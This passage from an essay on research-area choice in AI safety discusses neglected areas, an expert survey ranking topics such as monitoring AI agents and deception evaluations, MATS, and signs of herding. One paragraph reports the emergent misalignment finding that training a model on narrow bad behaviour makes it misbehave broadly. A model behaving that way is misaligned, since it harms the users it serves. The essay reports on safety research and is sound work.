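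Another commenter noted that in many fields most work is poor, partly because of bad incentives, while a few people do good work anyway. If those few are enough, we should care about how many capable people work on the hard problems, not what share of the field they make up. Someone close to several safety organisations, including METR and Redwood Research, which developed AI control, thought these organisations' work did address the main problem. This person argued that their staff care about the problem and would want to know if their research obviously couldn't help. Even an organiser of ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth praised as an exception, found his blanket dismissal silly and called research on debate vitally important.

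These replies weaken his verdict on the whole field more than they weaken his account of how people leave hard problems. A more favourable reviewer found that account insightful but thought researchers with good taste could do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the central problem.

The argument gives the graduate a good reason to spend a few weeks on a hard problem before ruling it out. She will probably make no progress, but if she sees an approach that others have missed, she may be far more useful there than in an area where many people could replace her. She should be careful about treating a finished paper as proof that a trial went well, since she could have finished it because the question was easy.

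A June 2026 post, *PSA: Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment*, complains that most of the AI safety community isn't trying to ensure that superintelligent systems share human values or follow instructions. Its short list of exceptions includes the Alignment Research Center and part of Google DeepMind. The conference study found 457 papers on alignment training alone, but most of them are about present models, so the post and the study can both be right. One commenter objected that aligning systems weaker than superintelligence also reduces the risk, and the post acknowledges uncertainty about where to draw the line.

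### What experts think is neglected

One way to look for areas that need people is to ask experts. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 experts to rate areas from a list of 105. Each expert gave the areas they knew a score from 1 to 5 for importance, meaning how much solving the area would reduce the risk of severe harm, and another for tractability, meaning how much progress an extra $10 million would bring within two years. An area's "promise" was its average importance score multiplied by its average tractability score.

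| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.3 |
| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.2 |
| Evaluations for deception and related behaviour | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.2 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 |
| Multi-agent security | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.3 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.8 |
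| Access control and protected interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.1 |

Evaluations and multi-agent work ranked very high, though both have few conference papers. The lowest-ranked areas included theories of why neural networks learn as they do, which is a different subject from agent foundations. Experts considered eliciting latent knowledge important but hard to advance quickly, much as Wentworth does. He treats the difficulty as a reason to find people who can make progress on it, whereas multiplying the scores for importance and tractability lowers its rank.

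The exact order means little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it a 5. If one had given it a 3, its promise score would have fallen to 18.4 and its rank to sixth. Only about one in ten invited researchers took part, and they rated their own fields, which they may well think more important than outsiders do.

Such a survey is also poorly suited to finding the most neglected areas, because an area with almost no researchers has almost nobody to rate it. O'Brien and colleagues mainly recruited people who had written important papers on the listed topics, and they left 29 of the 105 areas out of the ranking because too few people had rated them. They also didn't ask how many people already worked in each area, so a newcomer has to combine the survey's scores with a separate count.

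An earlier survey by AE Studio, a company that funds its own alignment research, found that alignment researchers didn't think the field was on track to solve alignment. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* treats this as support for approaches that few people have tried, which are AE Studio's speciality. But researchers can doubt that current work will succeed without believing that neglected work would do better. The surveyed researchers were also good at predicting which approaches their colleagues would find promising. This could be because they have all looked at the same evidence or because they have picked up their opinions from each other.

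Some leaders would prefer the next person to work outside technical research. In February 2026, 58 people attending a summit on existential risk each chose up to three of 14 fields that they thought most needed more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance were among the most popular, and only 15% chose technical AI safety. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views and given them essays promoting some of the answers.

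### Jobs, mentors and new results

O'Brien and colleagues warn that newcomers may follow the most visible labs or the most popular methods, though they did not measure this. Applications to MATS have risen about 20-fold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, but the number of mentors limits places, so many applicants probably take whichever area accepts them. The conference study credits MATS with leading 48 safety papers, more than any other organisation it tracked, although that count includes papers that mention the fellowship only in their acknowledgements. The topics MATS mentors choose to supervise therefore visibly affect what the field publishes.

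However, most of the growth in conference papers can't be due to mentors at safety organisations. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. By 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers that could be checked did, or about 16%. Most of the others presumably came from ordinary university and company groups, where people choose topics based on things like a supervisor's interests or what conferences accept. A newcomer who relies on conference counts learns mostly about those groups, and less about the organisations where she is likely to apply.

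A new result can quickly draw many researchers to a topic. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour could make it misbehave much more generally, which they called emergent misalignment. Within the year, the *Shallow review* listed 17 pieces of work on it and estimated that 10–50 people were studying it full-time. The discovery was surprising and easy for other groups to build on, so this may have been a good use of their time, but they may also have been following a fashion.

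Researchers seem to leave an area more slowly than they enter it. The same review found 44 pieces of work on sparse coding, which includes sparse autoencoders, from the year Nanda's team gave these autoencoders lower priority. Many of those projects must have started before the team published its disappointing results, and some researchers had good reasons to continue, since the autoencoders remained useful for discovery.

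Agent foundations may have lost people because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which pioneered the area, changed its mind about it. The staff estimate lists MIRI's technical research as having ended in 2024. One theorist commented that when MIRI more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that all work of this kind was doomed. MIRI's researchers knew the problems well, so their pessimism was real evidence, though mainly about the approaches they had tried.

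Money and determined founders can reverse such a decline. Sequent, a research organisation announced in June 2026, wants stronger theoretical grounds for believing that an AI system is safe before anyone builds it. It hopes to employ 40–80 people within a couple of years, according to Clark (2026, *Import AI 461*). The 2025 staff list had only 12 people under agent foundations and theoretical safety research combined. Some of Sequent's staff will come from existing groups, such as Timaeus, so the field will gain fewer new theorists than Sequent hires. Still, a student who starts training now because so few people work on theory may find many more doing so when she finishes.

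### Telling a useful crowd from a herd

These patterns fit more than one explanation because the counts describe areas, not the people who choose them. A fellowship could gather better evidence by asking applicants, before they commit to an area, which areas they had considered, how good they expected to be at each and why they preferred one. It could then record their offers and ask again after two years. If most people who wanted to work on control ended up in interpretability because it had more places, how researchers are spread across areas would reflect the supply of mentors more than anyone's judgement of what matters.

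The MATS matching process could provide a stronger test of how much a first placement affects where researchers settle. It presumably sometimes places two similar applicants in different areas because of a small difference in how mentors ranked them, and a study could compare many such pairs a few years later. If nearly everyone stayed in the area where chance had put them, the number of people in an area would be poor evidence that it suited them.

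To find out whether an area is too crowded, researchers would need to look at its weakest worthwhile projects. Experts could compare the last few projects mentors accepted in each area with the first few they turned down. If the last interpretability projects accepted were much less useful than the evaluations projects that just missed out, moving some people from interpretability to evaluations would help, however valuable interpretability was on average. The experts should come from several areas, since each may favour their own, and they should judge some of the projects again once the results are in.

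The timing of researchers' moves between topics could help identify herding. If researchers respond to evidence, those whose projects depend on a method should leave first after it produces a disappointing result. If they follow a leader, they should leave when someone prominent does, even if their own work is going well and they have learned nothing new about it. A survey would have to ask researchers for their reasons when they move, because a year later most will remember having had a good reason, whether or not they did.
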